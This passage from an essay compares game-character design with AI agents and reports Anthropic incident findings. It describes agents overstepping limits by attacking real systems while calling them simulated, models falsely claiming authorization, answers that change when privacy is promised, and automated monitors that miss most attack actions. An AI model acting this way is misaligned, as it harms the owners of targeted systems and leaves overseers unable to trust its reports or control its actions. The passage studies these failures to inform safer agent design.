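The models' answers to follow-up questions gave more reason for doubt. When researchers asked Opus 4.7 whether it was authorized to access the company's system, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had given permission and whether that permission covered a real company's systems, the model conceded every time that its actions weren't permitted. The internal research model said in 225 answers that it wouldn't proceed against a real target, but in 210 of them it carried on anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when researchers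 promised to keep its reply private, and in 13% otherwise.

None of this proves that the models were lying. Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 19% of the steps where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, one of these tools found signs in that activity that the surroundings were real. But the tool's output is sometimes made up, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

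Developers can't ignore the written reasoning either. In the research model's incident, the monitor would probably not have raised an alarm if the model hadn't noticed the harm and written about it. Developers therefore have to check stated reasons against actions. The makers of *F.E.A.R.* never needed to do this because their soldier's call for help only had to sound right.

### How much a narrow job helps

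A developer can recover some of a studio's advantages by giving an agent a narrow job. An agent that only changes airline bookings can work with a few tools, and the developer can check what it did in the airline's records. Narrowing the job is the best reply to the argument that general agents are too different from game characters for game practices to work, and it is enough for many business uses.

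However, an agent with a narrow goal can still have a broad job. The agents in the Anthropic incidents had a very narrow goal, finding one piece of secret text, and never pursued any other. The trouble came from the means available to them, which included the whole internet. Monitoring for suspicious actions is also difficult when the job itself involves breaking into computers. Anthropic estimates that the automatic review in its programming tool would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the research model's, possibly because the research model's attack looked like an ordinary exercise.

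The agents also lacked a harmless fallback for when no plan works, which every decent game character has. Orkin's rat goes back to patrolling when it can't find a way to kill the player. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up when its target became unreachable, and tried seven more times later, but the command didn't work. Anthropic replayed the research model's incident with clear permission to end a broken task without a penalty. When the replay began where the target had disappeared, the model gave up within four turns every time. When the replay began after the model had started wondering whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of cases.

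Limits stated in words similarly become less effective as the agent takes more turns. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays when the last thing in its context was a reminder of which systems were in scope. The rate was 40% when it had taken three turns since the reminder.
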